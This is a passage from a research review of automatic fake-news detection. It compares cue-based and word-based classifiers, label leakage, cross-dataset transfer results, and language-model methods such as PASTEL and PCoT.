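| Both | 1.000 | 0.879 | 0.517 |

Madhyastha attributes the perfect score on LIAR to the counts of each speaker's true and false statements, which reveal the labels, and treats 0.930 as the best meaningful result. But the simulated readers' prior beliefs come from the same counts, so the leak probably inflates that score too. On LIAR, "prior belief" is therefore the speaker's record, which measures source credibility rather than how well a claim fits what a particular reader believes. MultiFC is the fairer test, and there the simple features ranked claims better than the simulated readers did. Using both raised F1 but not AUC.

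In the ablations, the standard reader's beliefs had a correlation of 0.526 with LIAR's labels. Raising β from 1 to 100, so that the reader kept nearly all of the prior, reduced the correlation to 0.462. Madhyastha concludes that source credibility is the strongest indicator of truth, but this result shows only that relying less on the speaker's record worked better, and no ablation removed the record altogether.

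Removing the limit on reasoning about intentions did not change the average error across all claims, since about 92% of them do not attribute a belief or statement to anyone. But among the 427 that do, the average error was 0.450 for readers who ignored the attribution, 0.510 for those who noticed it without questioning the speaker's motive, and 0.340 for those who also questioned the motive. Madhyastha suggests that a little training in critical reading could therefore make people more vulnerable to disinformation. That finding would be important if it held for people, but the experiment used only simulated readers.

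### What interpretability costs and gains

The case for Cao and colleagues' approach is that a journalist or moderator needs reasons as well as a score. "This article has no quotations or links" is a reason someone can check and dispute. If a platform flags an article, the article's editor can point to evidence the program missed. Researchers can also look for features that unfairly bias the results against some outlets.

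The loss of accuracy also matters less if the more accurate classifier relies on accidents of the dataset. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined the ISOT collection, whose true articles come from Reuters. A classifier given only each article's subject label achieved a perfect F1 score, because true and fake articles had different labels. After Verma removed the labels, the agency's name and duplicate articles, a word-frequency classifier still scored 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words reduced this only to 0.926, so the remaining clues were evidently spread throughout the writing. They had little to do with truth in general, since the classifier ranked LIAR's statements only slightly better than chance.

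ReCOVery labels articles by publisher, so a classifier may score well by using similar shortcuts. Some of the baseline's lead probably comes from these shortcuts rather than from better detection of fake news. But the theory-based features can benefit from shortcuts too. Reliable newsrooms tend to include dates and attributions as part of their house style, so counting them may partly identify the newsroom. A fair comparison would test both classifiers on publishers missing from the training data.

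A classifier can be interpretable without relying on a small set of theories. In a linear word-frequency model, each word has its own weight, which is how Verma could identify and delete the most influential words. Researchers can also explain a more complex model after training it. *Misinformation Detection using Large Language Models with Explainability* (2025) applies SHAP and LIME to fine-tuned language models on GossipCop and a COVID-19 collection. LIME approximates the model around one prediction with a simpler model. Such methods can show that a model relied on the word "Reuters", which is useful for finding faults in the model but gives a reader no good reason to believe the article.

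Cao and colleagues' features are also less transparent than they look. Five of the ten rely at least partly on neural language models: scarcity, logical consistency, repetition, vagueness and the information gap. An editor can see that a model rated an article as vague, but not why. Counts of quotations and links are much easier to check.

They are also easier to fake. Suppose the author of the garden post writes 50 words, including one date and the phrase "according to a council engineer". The program would calculate a rate of 20 dates and 20 attributions per thousand words, and would treat the post as well supported without checking whether the engineer exists. If a platform showed authors this explanation, they could learn from it how to improve their score.

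## How well cue-based features transfer to new datasets

Cao and colleagues trained a separate model on each dataset, so their results do not show whether a cue-based detector would work on unfamiliar news. Cross-domain transfer is a detector's performance on a domain absent from its training data. A domain is a set of messages that share a topic, genre, platform or labelling method, and most researchers treat each dataset as one domain.

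### What changes from one dataset to the next

| What changes | Example | Why a detector may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | From elections to celebrity gossip | Politicians' names no longer help |
| Genre | From articles to tweets | A single sentence is too short for most measures of coherence |
| Outlet | From familiar websites to new ones | The detector has learned house styles |
| Time | From 2016 to 2021 | New events bring new names and rumours |
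| Labelling rule | From outlet ratings to fact-checks of single articles | "Fake" no longer means the same thing |

Differences in labelling between datasets are easy to overlook. Dell’Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, tested detectors on ten public English datasets, two of which put satire in the same class as real news. On those two, a detector that classified a satirical report as fake would be marked wrong, though most readers would say it was right.

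Researchers can also turn one dataset into two different tests by handling its labels differently. LIAR, the collection of political statements, uses PolitiFact's six-point scale. Dell'Oglio and colleagues counted "half-true" and better as real and everything else as fake. *Towards universal methods for fake news detection* (Pszona, Janicka and colleagues, 2022) dropped statements with the three ratings between "false" and "true", which are the hardest to place.

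Several of these changes usually happen at once. Moving from articles about an American election to tweets about COVID-19 changes the topic, genre, writers and year, so researchers cannot tell from a fall in accuracy which of them caused it.

### Which tests measure transfer

Researchers usually test a detector on a random split of one dataset, which measures how well it classifies new articles from that same dataset. To measure transfer, they either train on one dataset and test on another, or train on all the datasets but one and test on the one left out. Ten datasets give 90 tests of the first kind and ten of the second.

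Pooling several datasets and splitting the pool at random does not measure transfer, because articles from every dataset end up in both the training and test sets. Suppose one dataset holds 900 fake articles and 100 true ones, and another holds 100 fake and 900 true. A classifier might learn to tell the two datasets apart, perhaps by article length, and give every article the more common label in its dataset. It would be right on 90% of the pooled test articles but would have no basis for classifying articles from a third dataset.

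Dell'Oglio and colleagues ran both kinds of test, and their results show how much pooled tests can overstate performance on new datasets. They first trained DeBERTa, a pretrained language model related to BERT, on a pool with 200 items from each of the ten datasets. Its median F1 on the remaining items was 0.85. They then trained it on everything in nine datasets, at least 27,000 items each time, and tested it on the tenth. The median fell to 0.60. Evidently, including 200 items from the target dataset helped more than adding tens of thousands from other datasets.

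*Decoding Disinformation* (2025) presents a detector called X-FRAME as a step towards detection that works across domains. X-FRAME combines a language model with 104 features of style, source and social context, some of which correspond to the cues. Its developers pooled 286,260 texts from eight public datasets and split them at random, using 70% for training and 15% each for tuning and testing. It was 86% accurate overall, 97% on news articles and 72% on social media posts and short claims. All eight datasets contributed training examples, so none of these figures measures transfer to a new dataset. The lower accuracy on posts and claims shows only that they were harder to classify than news articles.

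X-FRAME's features also make it unusually easy to identify which dataset a text came from. One feature is the name of the source, which for some texts is the name of the dataset. The count of tweets about an article exists for only one dataset and the count of user mentions for only another. The developers entered zero wherever a count was missing, so any value above zero identifies the dataset. When they shuffled each feature's values to measure how much the model relied on it, the most important feature was a marker for rumours about the *Charlie Hebdo* attack, which belongs to a single dataset. The marker for a dataset called WELFake also ranked highly. *Decoding Disinformation* interprets this as sensitivity to events and reliable sources, but a marker for one dataset provides no information about the reliability of a newspaper outside it.

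The labels in one of the eight datasets are also a problem. They come from the Fake News Challenge and describe how an article relates to a headline. The developers relabelled "disagrees" as fake and the other three labels, including "unrelated", as real. An accurate article that contradicts a false headline therefore counts as fake news. *Decoding Disinformation* rightly describes the results as a sign of potential, not conclusive evidence of generalisation. A fair test would hold out each dataset in turn and remove the features that name the datasets.

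### Early evidence from small collections

In *Automatic Detection of Fake News*, Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) ran one of the first transfer tests, using two collections they had built. For the first, they took 240 accurate news excerpts on sport, business, entertainment, politics, technology and education, and paid crowd workers to write a false version of each. The second held 100 fake and 100 legitimate articles about celebrities, which they found on the web and checked against gossip-checking sites and other sources. Their features covered words, punctuation, grammar, readability and psychological categories such as words for emotion.

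Their classifier was about 75% accurate within either collection. *SGG* (2020) lists its accuracy as 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, when it was trained on the crowd workers' stories and tested on celebrity news, and 65% in the other direction. A neural system in *A Deep Learning Approach for Automatic Detection of Fake News* (2020) reached 54.3% and 68.5% respectively, and the method proposed in *SGG* reached 56% and 70%, so better classifiers recovered only part of the loss.

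The change of topic may not fully explain the poor transfer, because the collections differ in other ways too. Fake celebrity articles averaged 399 words and legitimate ones 709, while the crowd workers' stories were almost as long as the originals (132 words against 139). A classifier trained on the celebrity articles could learn that short means fake, which would not help on the other collection. Unlike the writers of celebrity gossip, the crowd workers also had instructions to imitate journalistic style. The best set of features was readability for the crowd workers' stories and punctuation for the celebrity articles.

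Janicka and colleagues tested more combinations in 2019, using four collections, and found that performance was about 20% worse on average when the training and test data came from different collections. Their follow-up, by Pszona and colleagues, used five collections and compared describing an article by its words and short phrases with describing it by 271 linguistic features, including parts of speech, readability, hedges such as "allegedly", and psychological word categories. In the table, AMT is the crowd workers' collection.

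| Training collection | Linguistic features, same collection | Linguistic features, other four | Words, same collection | Words, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 99% | 53% | 97% | 66% |
| ISOT | 98% | 60% | 99% | 59% |
| AMT | 80% | 47% | 40% | 60% |
| LIAR | 63% | 56% | 67% | 57% |
| FakeNewsNet | 70% | 59% | 75% | 60% |

On unfamiliar datasets, classifiers averaged 55% accuracy with linguistic features and 60% with words. This counts against the idea that abstract features transfer better because they do not depend on particular names and subjects. Even the best accuracy on LIAR after training on other data was only 63%, which a program could match by labelling every statement in the selection false.

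A classifier trained on AMT's linguistic features was 80% accurate there but only 38% accurate on ISOT, well below chance. The features still separated true articles from fake ones to some extent, but in the wrong direction. Reversing every answer would give 62% accuracy, but knowing to do that would require labelled articles from ISOT, and a detector has no such labels for a new source.

The same kind of wording can also be associated with true articles in one dataset and fake articles in another. In the Kaggle dataset, most phrases about Donald Trump were associated with true articles, although "Donald Trump" itself was associated with fake ones. In ISOT, "President Trump" was associated with fake articles. No theory of deception predicts this pattern, which probably reflects how the outlets in each dataset referred to him.

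Training on several collections helped a little. Detectors trained on 182 articles from each of four collections averaged about 65% accuracy on the fifth using words and 57% using linguistic features. Pszona and colleagues also tried keeping only the linguistic features that mattered in more than one collection, which raised average accuracy by four points. This is a sensible way to select features, but the improved detector was still wrong about four times in ten.

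### From outlet ratings to fact-checked links

These collections are small or poorly matched to what a platform would face. In *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection*, Hoy and Koulouri set a more realistic test by training detectors on publisher-level labels and testing them on articles that fact-checkers had judged individually.

The training data came from the 2020 and 2021 editions of NELA, which combine ratings of each outlet from seven assessment sites. Hoy and Koulouri left out the outlets with mixed ratings and took at most 285 articles from each of the others, so that no outlet would dominate. After removing dead pages, they had 10,529 articles labelled fake and 10,487 labelled true. For testing, they used articles that people had shared on Facebook since 2017 and independent fact-checkers had labelled. Each test used 500 fake and 500 true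 articles, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Hoy and Koulouri compared three kinds of information:

- **Words**, as simple frequencies or as embeddings from models such as BERT. They also tested a small Llama model with one billion parameters.
- **Style**, in five sets of between 21 and 118 features from earlier work. These cover punctuation, parts of speech, sentence length, readability, variety of vocabulary, sentiment and moral language.
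- **Advertising and links**, in four new features: the number of advertisements on the page, of links to other websites, of links to Facebook and of links to Twitter.

The four new features are based on the theory that people publish fake news for money. If they do, their pages should carry more advertisements, more links that earn commission, and stronger appeals to share.

| Detector | Accuracy on NELA | Accuracy on Facebook links | Fake articles caught | True articles wrongly flagged |
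|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 1.00 | 0.68 | 82% | 47% |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 1.00 | 0.71 | 95% | 53% |
| Neural network on word frequencies | 0.99 | 0.70 | 78% | 37% |
| Best style features | 0.89 | 0.73 | 73% | 27% |
| Style, advertising and links | 0.94 | 0.75 | 77% | 28% |
| Reduced set of 33 features | 0.91 | 0.76 | 79% | 27% |

BERT scored perfectly on NELA but was one of the worse detectors on Facebook links. The style-based detectors did better than BERT on the links, despite scoring lower on NELA. Label leakage probably explains much of BERT's NELA score, since that test used a random split.

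The last two columns matter more to publishers than accuracy does. Llama caught nearly all the fake articles, but it also flagged more than half of the true ones. The detector using the reduced set raised far fewer false alarms. A flag from it has a likelihood ratio of 79 ÷ 27, or about 2.9, compared with 1.7 for BERT. A ratio of 2.9 is still modest, and precision would be low on a platform where few links are fake.

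Part of the difference in false alarms may come from where each detector sets its cut-off. Raising the score at which Llama flags an article would flag fewer true articles but miss more fake ones. AUC would compare the detectors independently of the cut-off, but Hoy and Koulouri do not report it. The true articles in this test are probably also harder to classify than most, since fact-checkers tend to choose items that look doubtful.

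Style has a smaller advantage over words than the best results suggest. Averaged over every published combination of features and classifier, accuracy on the Facebook links was about 65% with words, 66% with style, and 68% with style plus advertising and link features. Style did better mainly when the classifier was a large set of decision trees. The choice of style features also mattered, as one of the five sets never exceeded 64% without the advertising and link features. This helps explain the conflict with Pszona and colleagues, since neither study shows a large general difference between style and words. Hoy and Koulouri also trained on 168 outlets, so learning the habits of any one outlet would have helped their classifiers less.

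The reduced set's result of 0.76 may also be inflated, because Hoy and Koulouri used Facebook data both to select its 33 features and to test them. They shuffled each feature's values and kept the features whose loss hurt the detector on both NELA and a sample of the Facebook links. This selection could explain the one-point gain over the full set. The full set's result of 0.75 is less affected by this problem, although it is the best of many combinations.

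Exclamation marks were the most important feature on both datasets, and the number of advertisements and words in capitals also ranked highly. Hoy and Koulouri collected all the text on each page instead of trying to isolate the article, because website layouts vary so much. Some of the exclamation marks may therefore come from menus, advertisements or appeals to subscribe. That might help a detector identify a disreputable site, but it is weak evidence about the article itself.

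Of the four cues, only source credibility is clearly present in these features, since advertisements and links may suggest that a source is selling something. Exclamation marks and capitals may put off readers who expect news to look sober. None of the features measures whether sentences fit together or contradict one another, and none compares the article with a reader's beliefs or an outside record. Links to Facebook don't measure general acceptability, because they are only invitations to share, and an unread article can have as many of them as a widely shared one.

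Theories can also disagree about a feature, such as the number of outside links. Cao and colleagues expect fewer links in fake news because they treat links as supporting evidence, while Hoy and Koulouri expect more because dishonest sites earn money from them. Both could be right about different links, since the count includes both references to official reports and advertisements for vitamins.

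### Twelve methods on ten datasets

Dell'Oglio and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. They tested twelve text-only methods, from simple word counts to language models, on datasets covering topics including celebrity gossip, American politics, the war in Syria, COVID-19 and the fire at Notre-Dame. The table gives the median F1 for some of the methods.

| Method | Trained and tested on one dataset | Trained on one, tested on another | One dataset left out |
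|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 0.765 | 0.520 | – |
| BERT | 0.805 | 0.510 | – |
| DeBERTa | 0.865 | 0.535 | 0.600 |
| MERMAID | – | – | 0.645 |
| Llama3-8B, without examples | 0.740 | 0.745 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3-32B, without examples | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.770 |

The table omits two results from the last column because the published scores of logistic regression and BERT are identical on all ten datasets, which suggests a copying error. The main finding, which does not depend on these results, is that DeBERTa was the best method on familiar data but was little better on unfamiliar data than logistic regression, a much simpler method that also scored close to chance there.

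MERMAID, a system designed for transfer, contains several specialised models and a component that weights them according to each item's content. It had the best score among the trained methods on six of the ten held-out datasets. However, it needs plenty of varied training data. When its training set had only 200 items from each dataset, the weighting component sent most items to the same specialised model, and F1 on a dataset about Islamic issues was 0.25.

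Dell'Oglio and colleagues also grouped the datasets to see which kinds of change lower performance most. They conclude that a change of genre lowers it even on its own. DeBERTa's scores only partly support this. After training on a dataset of articles, it averaged 0.57 on other article datasets and 0.53 on non-article datasets, which include social media posts and short claims. But after training on a non-article dataset, it also did slightly better on articles (0.55) than on other non-article datasets (0.52). Articles may have been easier to classify. The researchers acknowledge that the datasets differ in too many ways to isolate one cause.

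Qwen3-32B's scores are very stable, partly because of the test's design. Qwen was given no examples from any of the datasets, so changing the training set could not affect it, and the three columns are almost the same test repeated. The level of its scores is more informative than their stability. With no training on the task, Qwen did far better on these datasets than DeBERTa did after training on a different one.

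A dataset that is new to the experiment may not be new to Qwen. The datasets contain news and claims from 2007 to 2021, and most have been public for years, so Qwen's training data could include the articles, the fact-checks that refuted them, or the datasets with their labels.

The results are consistent with this suspicion but don't prove it. In the first test, Qwen scored 0.94 on Islamic issues, 0.86 on the Notre-Dame fire and 0.84 on COVID-19, all subjects with published refutations of widely circulated falsehoods. It scored 0.48 on reports from the war in Syria. But the trained methods also had difficulty with the Syrian reports, so the articles themselves may be harder to classify.

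Dell'Oglio and colleagues think that exposure to the datasets during training had a limited effect, because giving the models examples from another dataset sometimes lowered their scores. This is weak evidence, since a misleading example can confuse a model whether it is reasoning about a claim or remembering the answer. Lu and Setiawan's experiment is more concerning, because a smaller Qwen3 model recognised far fewer true claims after they hid the names and dates. A better test would use news published after the model's training text ends, as Dell'Oglio and colleagues propose for future work. Newer models may well score higher on the ten old datasets, but their training text is also more likely to contain the answers.

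### Specific details as a cue to deception

The psychology behind the cues is a reason to expect some features to transfer. Someone who describes a real experience can draw on memory, while a liar has to invent details and may avoid any that others could check. If so, lies should contain fewer specific details whatever their subject. Vogler and Pearl (2019), in *Using linguistically-defined specific details to detect deception across domains*, tested this idea on hotel reviews, essays on emotionally charged topics and answers to job interview questions.

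Earlier work had shown that word-based detectors lose accuracy as the test subject gets further from the training subject. Vogler and Pearl describe a study in which a detector trained on hotel reviews achieved an F1 of up to 0.78 on restaurant reviews but only 0.68 on reviews of doctors. In another, F1 on essays was about 0.70 when the training and test essays shared a topic, such as abortion or the death penalty, and just under 0.60 when they did not. A later detector that used grammatical structure reached 0.67 to 0.71 on new topics.

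In the researchers' own tests, specific details helped most when the training and test texts differed most in content. One would hope for this from a psychological cue, which should add more when familiar words don't already give the answer. The details mainly improved the detection of deceptive texts. When the content differed as much as possible, a classifier using only these features did far better on deceptive texts than on truthful ones.

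That imbalance limits how useful the cue would be for news. Vogler and Pearl suggest using such features where missing a lie is worse than raising a false alarm. On a platform where most articles are accurate, false alarms are the bigger problem.

News also differs from the texts they studied. A reporter usually describes events that other people saw, so an accurate report need not draw on the writer's own memory. A fabricator can copy the names, places and dates from a genuine report and change one fact, as the crowd workers did for Pérez-Rosas and colleagues. Zhou, Jain and colleagues found that words about perception hardly separated true news from fake, which suggests that at least part of the theory does not apply to news. The result for specific details is therefore a good reason to test them on news, but it does not show that they would work there.

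Verma, Dershowitz and colleagues, in *Domain-independent deception*, report some evidence that what a detector learns from one form of deception, such as fake news, phishing or job scams, can help it detect others. However, Vogler and Pearl note that decades of research on lying make a universal linguistic cue unlikely. These can both be true if there are several weak cues that each apply to only some kinds of deception.

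### What is known about each cue

Of the features tested, simple measures of style, advertising and links appear to transfer best. From NELA to the Facebook links, accuracy fell by 15 points with the reduced set, 16 with the best style features alone and 32 with BERT. However, these features cover only a small part of the theory behind the four cues. The poor results for linguistic features on the five collections also show that leaving words out of the features is not enough to make a detector reliable on new datasets.

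Almost no direct evidence shows whether message coherence features transfer to new datasets. The closest comes from Dogo and colleagues, who found that fake articles strayed further from their openings than true ones in all seven collections they studied. A feature that differs in the same direction across seven collections is less likely to reverse in an eighth, and no one has shown that consistency for most of the linguistic features. But Dogo and colleagues compared averages within each collection and did not train a detector on one collection and test it on another.

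The reported distances suggest that a cut-off chosen on one dataset would work poorly on another. In BuzzFeed-Political, the average distance was 0.237 for fake articles and 0.215 for true ones, so a cut-off of about 0.226 would lie between them. In the GMI collection, the averages were 0.458 for fake articles and 0.424 for true ones, so the same cut-off would probably flag most articles, whether true or fake. Fake articles had the higher average in both datasets, so it would help to compare each article with others from the same collection. This requires a batch of articles from the new source, but no labels.

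Contradictions might transfer better than distances between topics, because a contradiction means the same thing in gossip and in war reporting. Nobody appears to have tested this across datasets. The share of sentences linked by entailment, which Cao and colleagues used, would be a poor substitute for contradictions, and the importance rankings of their features changed from one collection to another.

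Only one small test has compared articles with known facts. Pszona and colleagues gave 2,000 articles from Kaggle and 2,000 from ISOT to a system that checks claims against Wikipedia. It found enough information to judge any claim in only 749 of the Kaggle articles and 283 of the ISOT articles. Its accuracy on these was 53% and 45%, no better than guessing. An old system restricted to an encyclopedia was unlikely to do well on news, so its low accuracy reflects missing evidence more than the value of message consistency as a cue.

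Source credibility is harder to measure in many new domains because they lack a record of the source's past claims. X-FRAME could calculate its speaker credibility score only for datasets that included this history. Counting advertisements avoids the problem because a program can do it on any web page.

None of these studies shows whether measures of general acceptability transfer. Dell'Oglio and colleagues deliberately left out information about how news spreads, and Hoy and Koulouri expect such features to become less common as platforms restrict access to their data. X-FRAME used counts of tweets and mentions, but each came from a single dataset. A proper test would need reactions to true and false messages on at least two platforms, recorded the same length of time after posting. Otherwise a detector could mistake a difference in the posts' age for a difference in their truth.

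## Using language models to judge the cues

Some of the language models in the transfer tests judged articles without any training examples. Researchers can ask such a model directly whether an article is misinformation, or ask about individual cues, such as missing citations, and combine the answers. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches in *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals* and named their cue-by-cue system PASTEL.

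### Nineteen questions about each article

PASTEL uses 19 credibility signals. Thirteen come from the Credible Web Community Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the organisation that sets web standards, and six from earlier studies. The W3C group has documented hundreds of signals that could help people or programs find trustworthy content.

Detecting such signals used to require a separate classifier for each signal, and researchers had few examples to train them on. Leite and colleagues knew of only one dataset with labels for several signals, and it covers 40 articles. Some tools still use separate classifiers. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes one that shows users where a text contains signals such as persuasion techniques or machine-written passages, and leaves them to interpret the results. Srba and colleagues argue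 that signals are especially useful when a claim is hard to verify.

PASTEL uses one language model for all 19 signals:

1. The program gives the model an article's title and text and asks one question, such as whether the article makes claims about correlation and causation. The model must answer yes, no or unsure.
2. The program asks the other 18 questions in separate prompts, so that the model doesn't see its earlier answers.
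3. Each answer becomes a vote. Every signal describes a fault, so its presence is a vote for misinformation and its absence a vote against. "Unsure" is an abstention.
4. A label model, which is a statistical model that estimates how reliable each signal is, weights the votes and combines them into a probability that the article is misinformation.

The table groups the signals by cue.

| Cue | What counts against an article |
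|---|---|
| Message consistency or general acceptability | No other reputable outlet reported the story |
| Message coherence | The headline stresses something different from the body |
| Source credibility | The article cites low-credibility sources |
| Supporting evidence | No evidence; no documents cited; no experts cited; openly unconfirmed claims |
| None of these directly | Bias, causal claims, polarising language, informal tone, personal opinion, emotional language, calls to action, clickbait, spelling errors, stereotypes, insults, sensationalism |

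Twelve of the 19 signals mainly concern tone and style. No signal directly covers whether the article contradicts itself, although a language model could attempt to judge that as easily as the others. The source credibility signal concerns the sources an article cites, not its publisher.

### Weighting the votes without labels

The simplest way to combine the votes is to follow the majority, but that gives a poor signal as much weight as a good one and counts similar signals twice. Leite and colleagues instead use weak supervision, training on noisy substitutes for true labels. Their label model estimates the accuracy of each signal from how often the signals agree, without using labels that show which articles are fake.

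Suppose two signals have accuracies *p* and *q*, on true and fake articles alike, and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

For example, the signals for sensationalism and emotional language agree on 58% of articles, and each agrees with the signal for missing citations on 62%. The left side of the equation is therefore 0.16 for the first pair and 0.24 for the other two pairs. The only accuracies above 50% that fit are 70% for sensationalism, 70% for emotional language and 80% for missing citations. Accuracies of 30%, 30% and 20% fit equally well, so the program requires the assumption that signals are right more often than wrong.

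However, sensational stories tend to use emotional language, so these two signals are unlikely to make independent errors. In the extreme case they always agree, though each is still only 70% accurate. A program that assumed independence would then estimate that both were 100% accurate and that missing citations, which is really the best of the three signals, was only 62% accurate.

A label model can avoid this mistake by accounting for pairs of signals that tend to agree. In this example it would also need at least one more independent signal, because a duplicate adds no information about accuracy.

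Correlation can also change the verdict on a single article. Suppose an article is sensational and emotional but cites documents, and the starting odds are even. With the true accuracies, counting the three votes separately gives odds of 7/3 × 7/3 × 1/4, or 1.36, a 58% chance that the article is misinformation. Counting the duplicated vote only once gives odds of 7/3 × 1/4, or 0.58, a 37% chance.

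Agreement shows only that the signals have something in common, which may not be falsehood. If most of the questions pick up tabloid style, the label model could learn to separate tabloid articles from sober ones. The same language model also answers all 19 questions, so a negative overall assessment of an article could affect many of the answers.

### Results with a 2023 model

Leite and colleagues used a version of LLaMa2-70B, an open model from 2023, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They tested it on PolitiFact, GossipCop, and the crowd workers' stories and celebrity articles collected by Pérez-Rosas and colleagues. The table gives macro F1 scores.

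| Method | PolitiFact | GossipCop | Crowd workers' stories | Celebrity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| PASTEL | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| RoBERTa, trained on labels | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

PASTEL performed far better than asking the same language model directly, "Does this article contain misinformation?" Asking about cues may not be the whole reason, because PASTEL also had 19 answers to work with instead of one, and its label model could adjust for a language model that answers "yes" too often. Asking the direct question in 19 wordings and combining the answers would have been a fairer comparison.

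The researchers also trained each system on one collection and tested it on the others. The reported mean score was 0.75 for PASTEL and 0.46 for RoBERTa, although the twelve published scores for each system average 0.74 and 0.47. After training on political news, RoBERTa scored only 0.21 and 0.25 on GossipCop, close to the 0.18 that a program would get by calling every article fake.

This comparison is uneven because PASTEL never learns from the training collection's labels, while RoBERTa learns to recognise fake news only from them. Changing the collection changes the weights of PASTEL's votes but not its questions or language model. Its stable scores therefore show that the weights carry over fairly well, not that it learned a general rule from one collection. On GossipCop, PASTEL scored between 0.67 and 0.69 whichever collection the weights came from. RoBERTa also reached 0.69 there after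 training on the celebrity articles, which cover the same subject.

### Which signals mattered

All 19 signals were more common in fake articles than in true ones, averaged over the four collections. This is encouraging, given that linguistic features changed direction in the transfer tests. Twelve signals had a statistically significant association with the labels in every collection. The six strongest were missing document citations, a misleading headline, missing evidence, sensationalism, missing expert citations, and the absence of reports by other outlets. Three of these concern supporting evidence, which was also the best single feature in Cao and colleagues' classifier.

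Other signals depended on the subject. Bias and polarising language were significant in both political collections but not in both entertainment ones, while informal tone and personal opinion showed the opposite pattern. Significance also depends on sample size, and GossipCop has 17,520 articles, while the collection of crowd workers' stories has 480. Calls to action were significant only in GossipCop, where even a tiny difference would be significant.

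Removing any one signal made little difference. The largest average drop in the score was 1.1%, from removing document citations, and removing any one of eight other signals slightly improved the score. Those eight included "missing evidence", even though it is strongly associated with the labels, probably because the questions about documents and experts overlap with it. Most of these changes are no larger than the variation between test runs, so they are a poor guide to which questions to drop.

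### What a flag means when fake news is rare

On average, PASTEL missed 32.8% of fake articles and flagged 10.8% of true ones. At those rates, if a platform ran it on 10,000 articles, 100 of them fake, it would catch about 67 of the fake articles and wrongly flag about 1,069 true ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fake articles | 67 | 33 |
| 9,900 true articles | 1,069 | 8,831 |

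Only 67 of the 1,136 flagged articles, about 6%, are fake. Removing all the flagged articles would take down roughly 16 true articles for every fake one. The flags could still help human checkers, who would find two thirds of the fake articles by reading about a ninth of the total. PASTEL would have to flag fewer than 0.7% of true articles for half of its flags to be right at the same recall.

PASTEL's error rates varied widely between datasets. It flagged 2.4% of the true articles as fake in the crowd workers' collection and 17.7% in PolitiFact, and it missed almost half of the fake articles in GossipCop.

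The fake articles PASTEL missed triggered 0.91 signals on average, compared with 7.57 for those it caught. Some gap is inevitable because PASTEL bases its decisions on the signals, but one this large suggests that lowering the threshold would recover few of the missed articles without causing many more false alarms.

### Adding knowledge of persuasion

Psychologists have found that people distinguish real from fake news better after learning about persuasive fallacies. *PCoT* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. The model first receives definitions of six persuasion strategies, then identifies and explains any that a text uses. The strategies are attacks on reputation, justification, simplification, distraction, calls to act or think in a certain way, and manipulative wording. In a separate prompt, the model receives the text and this analysis,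 and judges whether the text contains disinformation.

Prompts with the analysis had an average F1 of 0.815 across five models and five collections, compared with 0.711 for prompts without it. The score also rose, from 0.721 to 0.838, on the two collections that contained only articles published after the models' training data ended, so memorisation does not explain the gain.

In another test, the researchers gave the models a general definition of persuasion without naming any strategies. The average was still about 0.79, so roughly three quarters of the improvement remained. Most of the benefit apparently came from analysing persuasion before giving a verdict rather than from knowing particular strategies.

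The results also raise doubts about PASTEL's use of separate prompts. A single prompt covering all six strategies identified them more accurately than a separate prompt for each (F1 of 0.722 against 0.689). Having all the definitions in one prompt may help a model tell similar strategies apart.

Persuasion is weak evidence of falsehood. The models found at least one persuasion strategy in 92% of disinformation and 72% of credible texts, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Justification, which was about equally common in both, includes appeals to authority and to popularity, and these correspond to source credibility and general acceptability. Citing an expert can therefore count as persuasion in PCoT, while failing to cite one counts against an article in PASTEL.

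On texts where the models found no persuasion, PCoT's F1 was only 0.392. The score is low partly because F1 falls when the class it measures is rare. If a third of all texts are disinformation, only about an eighth of those without detected persuasion are. But the persuasion analysis can also make detection worse. With Claude 3 Haiku, it lowered F1 on these texts from 0.295 to 0.177, perhaps because finding no persuasion made the model less likely to label a text as disinformation.

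### Newer models and the direct question

Nobody appears to have repeated PASTEL's comparison using the leading models of 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, in which four models answered a direct question about true GossipCop articles. The table shows how many of these articles they wrongly called fake.

| Model | Entertainment news | Hard news |
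|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |

PASTEL flagged 13.2% of GossipCop's true articles as fake, so asking Claude or Gemini directly seems much less likely to raise false alarms. However, the study measured recall only for DeepSeek, which caught 51.3% of 347 fake entertainment articles. The other models might have missed more, since a model that never calls anything fake raises no false alarms. DeepSeek's results are close to those of PASTEL, which caught about 51% of GossipCop's fake articles. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that a direct question works about as well with some newer models as 19 questions did with LLaMa2.

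The form of the direct question may matter too. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), three smaller models rated the credibility of genuine news and false claims from 1 to 7, and all three rated the genuine news more than two points higher on average. A yes-or-no question discards such differences, so PASTEL should also be compared with a baseline that gives graded ratings.

Listing cues in a single prompt has had mixed results. In *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2025) gave small open models a codebook with definitions, examples and cues such as tone and source credibility. On two of the three fake news collections, the codebook worked only slightly better than simpler prompts.

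In a different task, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) had Llama 3.3 judge separately whether articles were factual, propagandistic, politically biased or misleadingly titled (*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*). The model used web searches for the factual judgement. Its answers had correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 with the majority view of three human annotators. This is evidence that a newer model can recognise individual signals.

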